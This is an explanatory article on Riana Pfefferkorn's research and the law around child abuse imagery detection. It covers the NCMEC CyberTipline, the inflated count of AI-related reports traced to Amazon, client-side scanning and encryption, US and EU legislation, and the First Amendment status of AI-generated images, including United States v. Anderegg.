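# Riana Pfefferkorn on encryption, AI-generated child abuse imagery and the law

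## Who is Riana Pfefferkorn, and how is child abuse imagery reported in the United States?

Riana Pfefferkorn is a lawyer and policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) who writes about encryption, government surveillance and the law on sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. These subjects overlap in the US system for reporting child abuse imagery. Technology companies supply nearly all the tips, and what they can find depends on how they build their services and on what the Constitution lets the government demand of them.

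Pfefferkorn studied law at the University of Washington, clerked for a federal judge in Puerto Rico and then practiced in the internet litigation group of the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. Clients in private practice included startups and large technology companies, and much of Pfefferkorn's later work concerns what such companies should have to do. Pfefferkorn moved to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2015, then to the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, and began the fellowship at HAI in summer 2024. The current biography, Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*, also lists a non-resident fellowship for 2026-2027 at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organization. Pfefferkorn has no technical training, and first focused on encryption policy at Stanford, according to an interview, Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*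 (2024).

Most specialists now prefer the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, to "child pornography", which US statutes still use but which wrongly implies consent. The usual way to find CSAM at scale is hash matching. Software turns each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that someone has already confirmed as CSAM, so nobody has to look at the picture again. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain the two main types of hash, neither of which can recognize a new image. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only identical files, so resizing a picture is enough to prevent a match. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar codes to similar pictures, so it can catch compressed or altered copies, but it occasionally produces a false match.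 Some tools let a company decide how close two codes must be to count as a match.

Hash matching on a company's servers also requires the company to be able to see the file. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. Client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's own device, is the most disputed proposal for getting around this.

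### From platform to police

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires an online platform to report to the CyberTipline when it gains "actual knowledge" of an "apparent violation" of the CSAM laws on its service. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the government, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Its staff try to work out where the user and the child are, then pass the report to one of 61 regional task forces that support local police, to a federal agency, or to police abroad. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

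No federal law requires platforms to search for CSAM. Section 2258A disclaims any such duty because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts warrantless searches by the government but generally not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to search, they would become government agents and need warrants. Courts could then throw out evidence found without one, which would undermine the prosecutions the mandate was meant to support. Defendants have often argued that the duty to report CSAM already makes platforms government agents, but courts have rejected this argument because the companies choose to search.

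Companies vary widely in how hard they look for CSAM. In 2023, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267. The gap reflects their search efforts at least as much as the amount of CSAM on their services.

Platforms that do look for CSAM have strong incentives to report too much, as Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, a paper mainly about the First Amendment. Failing to report real CSAM can bring heavy fines and terrible publicity, while reporting something lawful carries almost no legal risk because federal law largely shields platforms from liability. If an explicit picture shows a 22-year-old who could pass for 17, a moderator cannot tell that the person is an adult, and the platform reports it to NCMEC because the duty covers "apparent" violations. The statute punishes only a knowing and willful failure to report, which should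 protect honest mistakes, but a company gains nothing by relying on that protection. AI makes the problem worse, since telling a realistic generated image from a photograph takes time and expertise that front-line moderators lack. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report both and leave NCMEC and the police to tell them apart.

### The 2024 study of the CyberTipline

Pfefferkorn, Shelby Grossman and seven other authors at the Observatory studied how well the people downstream cope with that sorting. They interviewed 66 people, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff, eight US police officers, and a smaller number of prosecutors and defense attorneys. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. The authors acknowledge that the platforms that took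 part make at least some effort to find CSAM, so the study probably makes the industry look better than it is. Telegram, by contrast, filed no reports at all in 2023.

The main finding is that police receive more reports than they can investigate and find it hard to tell which to pursue, because two reports can look almost identical even when one leads nowhere and the other leads to a person who is abusing a child. Estimates of the share of US reports that end in an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%. Nobody knows what the share would be if police investigated every report, though many interviewees thought it would be higher.

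Grossman and colleagues attributed the problem to several causes. Many platforms leave important fields blank in their reports. Some fail to mark widely shared memes as such, so officers lose hours closing useless cases. These memes can meet the legal definition of CSAM even when people share them in outrage or as a bad joke. NCMEC also struggled to modernize its software, partly because technology companies kept hiring away its staff.

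Two court decisions complicated the handling of reports. In *Ackerman* (2016) a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, and in *Wilson* (2021) another held that investigators need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform had opened. Other appeals courts don't require a warrant if the file's hash matches that of a previously viewed image. NCMEC cautiously stopped opening unviewed files, so its analysts' ability to look at the evidence came to depend on whether the platform had marked "File Viewed by Company" on the reporting form. In 40% of the actionable reports with attachments that went to the task forces in 2023, the platform had marked none of the files as viewed or public. *Ackerman* also made NCMEC wary of giving platforms written advice, in case the advice turned them into government agents too.

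The report recommends that platforms assign engineers to the reporting software, fill in the fields that locate offenders and victims, and attach the file itself, since a hash alone is of little use to an investigator. It also recommends that Congress give NCMEC more money for technical staff without taking it from the task forces. The official summary, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, adds that an organization other than NCMEC should publish the list of the most important fields, which would avoid the constitutional difficulty, and that the Supreme Court should settle the dispute over unviewed files. The report also called for platforms to keep reported material for at least 180 days instead of 90, and Congress went further in the REPORT Act by requiring a year. This was an early success, and Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking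 Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, pointed to several key improvements within months of the report's publication.

One smaller recommendation reads differently now. The authors urged platforms to use another box on the form, labeled "Generative AI".

### What 485,000 reports contained

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The article's headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill on AI training data later cited the article as evidence.

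The figure counted reports on which a company had ticked the "Generative AI" box. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a tick means the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. Pfefferkorn had learned from interviews for a May 2025 study that companies used the box more loosely. They could also tick it for a typed request for abuse images, an attempt to upload a known image to an AI tool, or a known image in a collection of training data.

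Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon's ticks referred to material found in data it was gathering to train AI models. Amazon had run hash matching over the data and reported the hits. In the investigation, which also ran as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which the spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives". Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said police could do nothing with the reports because Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from.

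Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day and published the text as *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports (380,000 out of 485,000) involved no AI-generated CSAM. The true share could be higher, because the other 105,000 reports had the same ambiguous box ticked. Pfefferkorn faulted Amazon for its filing habits but held NCMEC responsible for the form, since NCMEC designs it and had known for at least a year that companies interpreted the box differently. Pfefferkorn asked for options that would state what part AI had played in each case. In a later addition, Pfefferkorn also wondered why nobody had clarified this sooner, given that filings from Amazon's AI division had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

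NCMEC replied within a day. It said it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul meant to allow more detailed reports, but that companies decide almost entirely what to include and no form can make up for what they leave out. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC added that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon said in a statement published in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack actionable detail. Both accounts may be true, in which case NCMEC knew the reports lacked detail but didn't know that most were wrong.

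In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 training-data reports from 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon withdrew the remaining 99.6% as false positives. If that rate held throughout the year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports from the first half concerned CSAM of any kind. Pfefferkorn's letter, which was meant to correct the public record, had at first described all 380,000 as matches to known CSAM. The addition a day later said only that many seemed not to be.

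A detector can have a failure rate of 99.6% without being very bad. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned billions of items. Even if the total were only one billion, only about one item in 900 would have been a false match. Real CSAM was far rarer than that in the data, so false matches far outnumbered true ones. A company that scans on this scale needs either a strict threshold or people to check the hits before reporting them. Amazon says it has since added filters.

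NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in all of 2025, out of 21.3 million reports of all kinds. This time it published a breakdown, in *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
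| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ |

Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, and the listed categories account for roughly 330,000 of them. In its annual report, NCMEC combines three of the rows to count more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. Most of these are in the row of 145,000, which as worded seems to include people who gave an existing abuse image to an AI tool, whether or not the tool produced a new one.

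These numbers also count against Pfefferkorn. The addition to the letter concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM "are very low-volume", and the letter itself relied on a remark by McNulty that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". In Bloomberg's story, the remark follows a passage on companies scanning their training data, so it probably referred only to reports from those scans. OpenAI alone filed 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. The checkbox leads to undercounting as well as overcounting. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved markedly in early 2026, but neither publication describes a replacement for the single checkbox.

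The 2024 forecasts were only partly right. Pfefferkorn's February paper quoted a prediction that realistic AI imagery would bring "hundreds of thousands of reports" and overload the system. That April, Grossman and colleagues warned of millions of new images that no hash list would recognize, and judged that a million unique ones would be more than NCMEC could manage. Hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports did arrive, but excluding Amazon's, they made up about 2% of the CyberTipline's total in 2025, and many of them involved no newly made image. Pfefferkorn was right about the incentive for companies to report everything that might be CSAM and leave others to sort it out. A cautious company did this, but its reports came almost entirely from scanning data for AI models rather than from what the models produced.

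AI-generated abuse imagery may still be increasing. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down, identified more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. These are far smaller than the CyberTipline's totals, but they count images the hotline has identified as AI-generated rather than boxes that companies have ticked.

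## Can abuse images be found without weakening encrypted messaging?

Client-side scanning would let companies keep using hash matching after they adopt end-to-end encryption. Pfefferkorn has argued against client-side scanning since 2019, mainly because of what governments could do with the scanner once it existed. In 2021, she surveyed companies about how they find abuse without reading messages.

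### How a scanner on the phone would work

In the version that Pfefferkorn criticized, a messaging app computes each picture's hash on the sender's phone and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM before encrypting the picture. If the app finds a match, it alerts the company, whose staff review the picture. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Content Moderation, Encryption, and the Law*, that designers have to hide the list from users and that some systems send a digest of the picture to a server for comparison.

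In August 2021, Apple published an unusually detailed design for finding abuse images in photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage, rather than in messages. Each iPhone would compare these photos with a scrambled hash list stored on the phone and attach an encrypted record of the comparison to every upload. Apple could open the records of matching photos only after an account had reached about 30 matches. A reviewer would then check low-resolution copies before Apple reported the account to NCMEC. To prevent any one government from adding other pictures to the list, Apple would use only hashes supplied by child safety organizations in at least two countries.

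If the threshold is low, company staff will look at innocent people's private pictures whenever the software makes a mistake, but if it is 30, someone who sends a single abuse image goes unnoticed. Finding new images, including AI-generated ones, requires a classifier, a model that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. Its estimates are less reliable than matching pictures against known images.

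Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact, so a hacker who intercepts a message still gets only scrambled data. But people who use encrypted apps expect that nobody else will learn anything about what they send, and a scanner that reports to the company violates that expectation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that client-side scanning would leave encryption's guarantees "hollow" (EFF). Grimmelmann thinks much depends on who receives the result. A scan that informs only the people in the conversation seems reasonably private, while one that checks messages against a government's list and reports back to the government is a bigger intrusion.

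### The Winnie-the-Pooh argument

The software flags any image that matches a hash on its list, whatever the image shows, so whoever controls the list could add a political cartoon or a photograph of a protest. Pfefferkorn made this argument in October 2019, writing that client-side scanning "would start with CSAM, but it would not stop there". Pfefferkorn gave the example of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that stops users in China from sending phrases such as "Tiananmen Square" and pictures of Winnie-the-Pooh, a common way of mocking President Xi Jinping. WeChat can do this because it isn't end-to-end encrypted, but client-side scanning would allow the same censorship in end-to-end encrypted apps too.

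Seven months later Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found that WeChat was also monitoring users outside China to train its censorship of users inside the country. Pfefferkorn, in *Client-Side Scanning and Winnie-the-Pooh Redux (Plus Some Thoughts on Zoom)*, called this some vindication and explained how one country's censors could use a scanner built for another. Even if the United States only ever wants an app to look for CSAM, once the scanner exists China can demand that the company also search for banned images, for which China already has the hashes. If the company refuses, China can arrest its local employees, seize its servers or shut it out of the market. Governments already do such things. Brazil has arrested executives of Google and Facebook, and several countries have blocked Twitter.

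The WeChat case shows that at least one government wants this kind of censorship and that its effects can cross borders. It doesn't show that a foreign company would give in, since WeChat is a Chinese company and the scanning appears to happen on its own servers. Pfefferkorn (2022) points out in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* that companies already use similar fingerprints to look for terrorist content and copyright infringement. The technique is therefore not confined to CSAM, though companies and lawmakers adopted these other uses openly.

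### Pressure through liability: the EARN IT Act

The US Congress has tried to influence companies through the threat of lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post, though not from federal criminal law. The EARN IT Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2020, would have exposed companies to state prosecutions and private lawsuits over CSAM unless they earned protection, chiefly by following "best practices" drafted by a commission led by the attorney general.

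Pfefferkorn analyzed a leaked draft that January and concluded that it would implicitly ban end-to-end encryption. The attorney general, William Barr, was campaigning against encryption and was likely to treat it as bad practice. A company would then have had to choose between encrypting its users' messages and keeping its protection from potentially ruinous lawsuits. Pfefferkorn also saw the bill as a way around a 1994 wiretapping law that lets companies offer encryption they cannot undo.

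The sponsors later made the best practices voluntary and removed the protection for CSAM claims. The 2022 version said that using encryption could not by itself make a company liable, but it let courts consider encryption as evidence, so a victim's lawyer could present encryption as a sign of recklessness. Pfefferkorn thought this version was more dangerous than the first. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. In June 2025 the committee approved another bill that relies on liability, the STOP CSAM Act. It would let victims sue companies that recklessly facilitate child exploitation, with a defense for services that cannot remove the material without compromising encryption.

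Pfefferkorn objects that this kind of pressure could backfire under the Fourth Amendment, just as an outright order to scan would. If the government leaves a company no realistic alternative, defendants can argue that the company's scanning was no longer voluntary. They could cite *Skinner* (1989), in which the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug tests as government searches even where the rules only permitted the tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them. If a court reached the same conclusion about scanning, it could exclude the images and everything investigators found because of them.

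This argument is strongest against an outright order to scan and fairly strong against the first EARN IT bill, under which the government would have written the practices. It is weaker against the later versions. The risk of lawsuits leads companies to take many precautions without making them government agents, and a company could respond with better reporting tools or age checks instead of scanning. The Supreme Court has also allowed evidence that police gathered in good faith under a statute that was later struck down, so some early convictions would probably survive.

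### Finding abuse without reading messages

Companies that cannot scan encrypted messages need other ways to find abuse. Pfefferkorn calls a technique "content-oblivious" if it works without the company being able to read users' messages at will. User reports count, because the recipient chooses to show the company the message. So does analyzing metadata, which is information about an account or message, such as its IP address or how many messages it sends per minute.

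Pfefferkorn sent a survey to 58 people connected with more than 50 organizations and analyzed answers from 13 people at 11 organizations. Their services ranged from a hobby site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with two billion. She asked respondents which techniques they used, which of 12 types of abuse their metadata analysis and reporting tools covered, and whether scanning, metadata or user reports worked best against each type. All 13 accepted user reports, nine used metadata, and nine scanned content automatically.

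For seven of the 12 types, the table shows how many respondents rated each technique most useful. The other respondents didn't know, declined to answer or said that the question didn't apply.

| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and enticement of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
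| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 types of abuse. CSAM was the clear exception, and the results were quite different even for grooming, the other child safety offense in the survey. Pfefferkorn inferred that encryption would harm the detection of CSAM much more than the detection of other abuse. Laws that require automated scanning for hate speech or terrorism would therefore impose a method that companies don't find very useful.

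Three tiny sites account for part of this result. Among the ten large providers alone, user reports lead for only five types of abuse, and scanning moves ahead for grooming and phishing. But metadata leads for another three, so techniques that don't require access to messages still lead for eight of the 12 types. CSAM still differs from the other types, with six large providers choosing scanning for it and one choosing user reports.

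The sample was small and came largely from the professional contacts of Pfefferkorn and a supervisor. Respondents described their own employers' work, and the survey didn't define "most useful" or ask for reasons. One likely reason for the CSAM result is that people who willingly trade such images don't report each other. Poor reporting tools may also contribute, since only eight of the 12 services with in-app reporting let users report CSAM specifically, while 11 let them report spam. A small Facebook study found that people who shared CSAM without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one, so many recipients may be willing to report it.

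User reports can work in encrypted apps without letting people invent evidence. With a technique called message franking, the app attaches a cryptographic stamp to each message. The company learns nothing from the stamp unless the recipient reports the message. The stamp then proves that the sender sent it. Grimmelmann told Hendrix that this probably complies with US wiretap law, though some courts might treat the stamp as part of a message's contents.

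Pfefferkorn asked companies that introduced encryption to publish detection figures from before and after the change. Meta began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023, and the CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before. Those figures overstate the fall, because companies had started to bundle related reports. The 2024 reports covered about 29 million incidents. Encryption probably explains some of the remaining fall, which would fit what Pfefferkorn's respondents said about CSAM.

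### Could a scanner be safe enough?

The survey therefore supports part of the case for client-side scanning, because encryption disables the technique companies find most useful against CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy, according to the news site anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

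In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson and 13 other security researchers argued that scanning on phones creates risks that scanning on a company's servers does not. Attackers can study software on their own devices and learn to alter abuse images so that they no longer match the list, or to make innocent pictures that do. Because the list is secret, users can't check that it contains only CSAM. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its hashing software from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such cases.

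Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ, answered critics of client-side scanning in their 2022 paper *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They said they had found no reason why it could not be safe in many situations, though they accepted it needed more work. They proposed that child protection groups in several countries jointly control the list of known images, with cryptographic proof that nobody has tampered with it. They also objected to treating online child abuse as a single problem. A tool for finding known images that offenders trade is of little use against grooming, where software might instead warn the child without reporting anyone.

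These safeguards work well against a government that secretly adds pictures to the list. They help much less in Pfefferkorn's main example, where a government openly orders a company to use a second list and threatens its employees if it refuses, because no cryptographic proof can protect those employees. Levy and Robinson could reply that such a government can already order a company to build a scanner from scratch. That is true, but a company that already had a scanner could no longer answer that it has no such system, and complying would be cheaper.

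Apple eventually accepted much of the critics' argument. It paused the plan after a few weeks of protest and dropped it in December 2022. When a child safety group asked why, Apple replied in August 2023 that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple had a commercial interest in calming its customers and had never searched hard for CSAM, but it had also designed the safeguards it decided not to rely on. Pfefferkorn notes that two researchers who designed a similar system also came to consider it dangerous.

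Opponents of government access to encrypted data usually argue that criminals and foreign spies would exploit it too. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, considers this argument incomplete. Cryptographers are working on ways to give police access without weakening security for everyone else. If they succeed, people who rely only on the security argument will have no argument left, though many would surely still object. Monteiro sees signs of a broader objection in the response to Apple's scanner. The history of the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan for encrypted phones whose keys the US government would hold, also suggests that security isn't the only concern. Nobody ever found a flaw that exposed the encrypted data, and the plan failed largely because of the harm to business and innovation.

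Monteiro doesn't say what the missing part of privacy is. Pfefferkorn partly answers this in her posts, which mostly warn that governments will misuse a scanner even if it works exactly as designed, and that people who know about it will censor themselves. But the first warning depends on a prediction about governments. Someone who objects to a perfectly secure scanner that could only ever look for CSAM needs a further principle, perhaps that nobody should search private conversations without a reason to suspect the people in them.

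### The European negotiations

That principle is now central to a dispute in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse that opponents call "chat control". The original draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages, which the European Parliament and eventually the member states rejected, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. In July the EU adopted a temporary regulation that lets companies scan other messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028. The regulation exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

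The Parliament and the member states still disagree about unencrypted messages. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without a deal on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine of them want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known material, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular suspects, and to require a judge's approval.

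The Parliament's position almost reverses the American one. US courts tolerate company scanning because it is voluntary. The Parliament objects to voluntary scanning because it covers everyone, but would accept compulsory searches if a judge approved each one. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) quotes Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, rejecting the idea that mass surveillance without suspicion becomes lawful because companies choose to carry it out.

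Encryption may also be under negotiation again. According to a document leaked on December 1, Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, has proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, Reuter reports. France had earlier described giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to the Parliament, which suggests that at least some governments see it as something to trade. The change would not force any company to scan, so an app such as Signal could decline. But it would give legal cover to a company that wanted to build a scanner, and Pfefferkorn argues that the problems begin once a scanner exists.

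Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and negotiators hope to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary regulation remains in force until April 2028, including its exemption for encrypted messages.

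## When is an AI-generated abuse image illegal in the United States?

An AI-generated sexual image of a minor is illegal in the United States if it harms a real child or is obscene. Otherwise the First Amendment probably protects it, however realistic it looks. Pfefferkorn applied these rules to generative AI in the February 2024 paper. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on almost exactly the situation that the paper had called "the closest question".

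Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children even when they aren't obscene, because making such images involves abuse, circulating them hurts the child again, and selling them gives people a reason to make more. These harms don't depend on whether the work has artistic value. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone, which might not be obscene but is still CSAM.

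### Why the Supreme Court protected virtual images

In 1996 Congress expanded the definition of child pornography to include any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down the words "appears to be" in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a virtual image records no crime and its production creates no victims, so *Ferber* did not apply. The ban also covered images that were not obscene, which included a good deal of protected speech.

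The Court also rejected the government's three other arguments. The government said virtual images could encourage pedophiles to abuse children or help them groom victims. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech just because it might encourage a crime or is unfit for children to see. The government also said it could not eliminate the market for real abuse images while virtual ones were legal. The Court found this implausible, because if buyers accepted either kind, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children. Finally, the government said better computer imagery would make it hard to prove a picture showed a real child. Kennedy replied that banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down".

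The last argument has held up best, because AI has produced the technology the government feared. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in 2002 that some regulation of virtual images might be justified if technology ever began to defeat prosecutions.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It changed the definition used in section 2252A, the main child pornography statute, to cover computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" images of a real minor. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how this differs from "appears to be". Three senators, including Joe Biden, warned at the time that the new definitions risked being unconstitutional. But no court had ruled on the wording by February 2024, perhaps because earlier computer images were not realistic enough to meet it.

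The act also created section 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors and explicitly covers minors who do not exist. Because it relies on *Miller* rather than *Ferber*, it should survive even if a court strikes down the new definition in section 2252A. Prosecutors had seldom used it, possibly because obscenity takes more work to prove. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 138 court decisions citing section 1466A and 7,475 citing section 2252A.

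### Three questions about an image

Pfefferkorn reduces all this to three questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the government can probably ban the image.

| Question | Law that applies if the answer is yes | How firm the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image obscene? | Section 1466A | Firm for distribution, but one appeals court has now made an exception for possession at home |
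| Does it show an identifiable child? | Section 2252A | Fairly firm, though one appeals court reasons differently |
| Did the AI model's training data include photographic CSAM? | Section 2252A, probably | A plausible argument that courts have not tested |

If the answer to all three questions is no, the image is protected speech under current precedent. Such images are probably few, because most sexually explicit images of children are obscene. One appeals court has described a "very narrow" exception for inoffensive depictions of consenting, older-looking teenagers. In 2022, another appeals court overturned a section 1466A conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent.

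Relying on obscenity law is risky because local juries decide what offends their community. Pfefferkorn points out that US courts and juries treated same-sex material as obscene well into the 1990s, and worries that in close cases, jurors who associate gay people with child abuse will convict on that basis. This bias should matter little when an image shows a young child, since almost any jury would find the image obscene. It is more likely to matter with images of older teenagers, though prosecutors may avoid those cases because they could lose them.

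Most appeals courts that have considered the question hold that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images, which make a real, identifiable child appear to be in a sexual scene. Nobody abused the child to make the picture, but it damages the child's reputation, privacy and emotional health. The Eighth Circuit held in 2014 that the First Amendment does cover a morphed image made without any picture of abuse. It upheld the charge anyway, because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child from the harm of distribution. That reasoning could lead to a different result if the image stayed private. Section 2252A doesn't ban merely possessing a morphed image, or making one without intending to distribute it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 doesn't fill this gap, because it deals with publication and threats to publish.

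The training-data question is the most uncertain. Pfefferkorn argues that images from a model trained on photographic CSAM have real victims, because their production depends on abuse pictures whose continued circulation harms the children in them. Trading such pictures to train models could also give someone a reason to abuse more children. Both arguments follow *Ferber* closely. But a court would have to accept that a child whose picture was among many in a training set was "used" in making a new image that may look nothing like that child.

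In December 2023 David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, reported that LAION-5B, a popular dataset for training image generators, contained links to at least 1,000 known abuse images. The organization behind the dataset took it down, but many people already had copies. If any abuse image in the training data is enough, the theory could apply to everything a model trained on LAION-5B produces, including adult pornography and pictures with nothing sexual in them. Pfefferkorn calls this a new conundrum and does not claim to have solved it.

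The theory is more convincing when someone has deliberately trained a model on abuse images. Pfefferkorn found that existing law apparently doesn't ban having or sharing such a model, because the model doesn't contain the images. Congress could ban both, much as it bans devices made mainly for eavesdropping. Pfefferkorn would punish only people who knew how the model had been trained, so that nobody would go to prison for using an ordinary image generator without knowing about LAION-5B.

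### Can defendants just say "it might be AI"?

Thomas worried that people with real abuse images would escape conviction by claiming that a computer had made them. The prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a real child was involved, even if the defendant never raises the issue. But Pfefferkorn found that this defense has rarely worked. Courts let juries decide from the images whether the child is real, without requiring expert testimony, and they don't make prosecutors rule out every other way someone could have made a picture. A defendant needs evidence about the particular images in the case, not just the fact that image generators exist.

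Most of this record comes from a time when computer-generated images were easy to recognize or expensive to make. Pfefferkorn acknowledges this, but argues that defendants also lost because they never connected the technology to their own images. That reason still applies. But a jury in 2026 has much more reason than a jury in 2006 to doubt that it can recognize a real image by sight, and defense experts can make a stronger case. Pfefferkorn expected both sides to need forensic experts more often and urged Congress to fund better ways of telling real images from generated ones, provided that defense lawyers also get access to them.

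Prosecutors can also avoid the problem by charging only the photographs, since people who possess AI-generated abuse images often have photographic ones too. The government did this in a 2022 Alabama case in which the defendant had more than 100,000 computer-generated images.

Even if the defense started to succeed, Pfefferkorn would oppose banning virtual images in response, because a ban would treat acquittals as mistakes, on the assumption that the defendants were guilty of something the government had failed to prove. This is a good answer to someone who wants a ban because juries acquit, but a weaker one to the complaint that investigators waste time looking for children who don't exist, since that happens whether or not anyone goes to trial.

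### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent apparent AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Meta noted that an image looked computer-generated but reported it anyway, as Pfefferkorn expected platforms to do. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator, to make hundreds of images of young children on his laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with sending them to a child under 16. According to Judge Lee's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), they conceded that the images showed no actual child.

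The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On August 25, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal, holding that section 1466A was unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg's possession of obscene virtual images at home. The appeal did not involve the other charges, which still stand.

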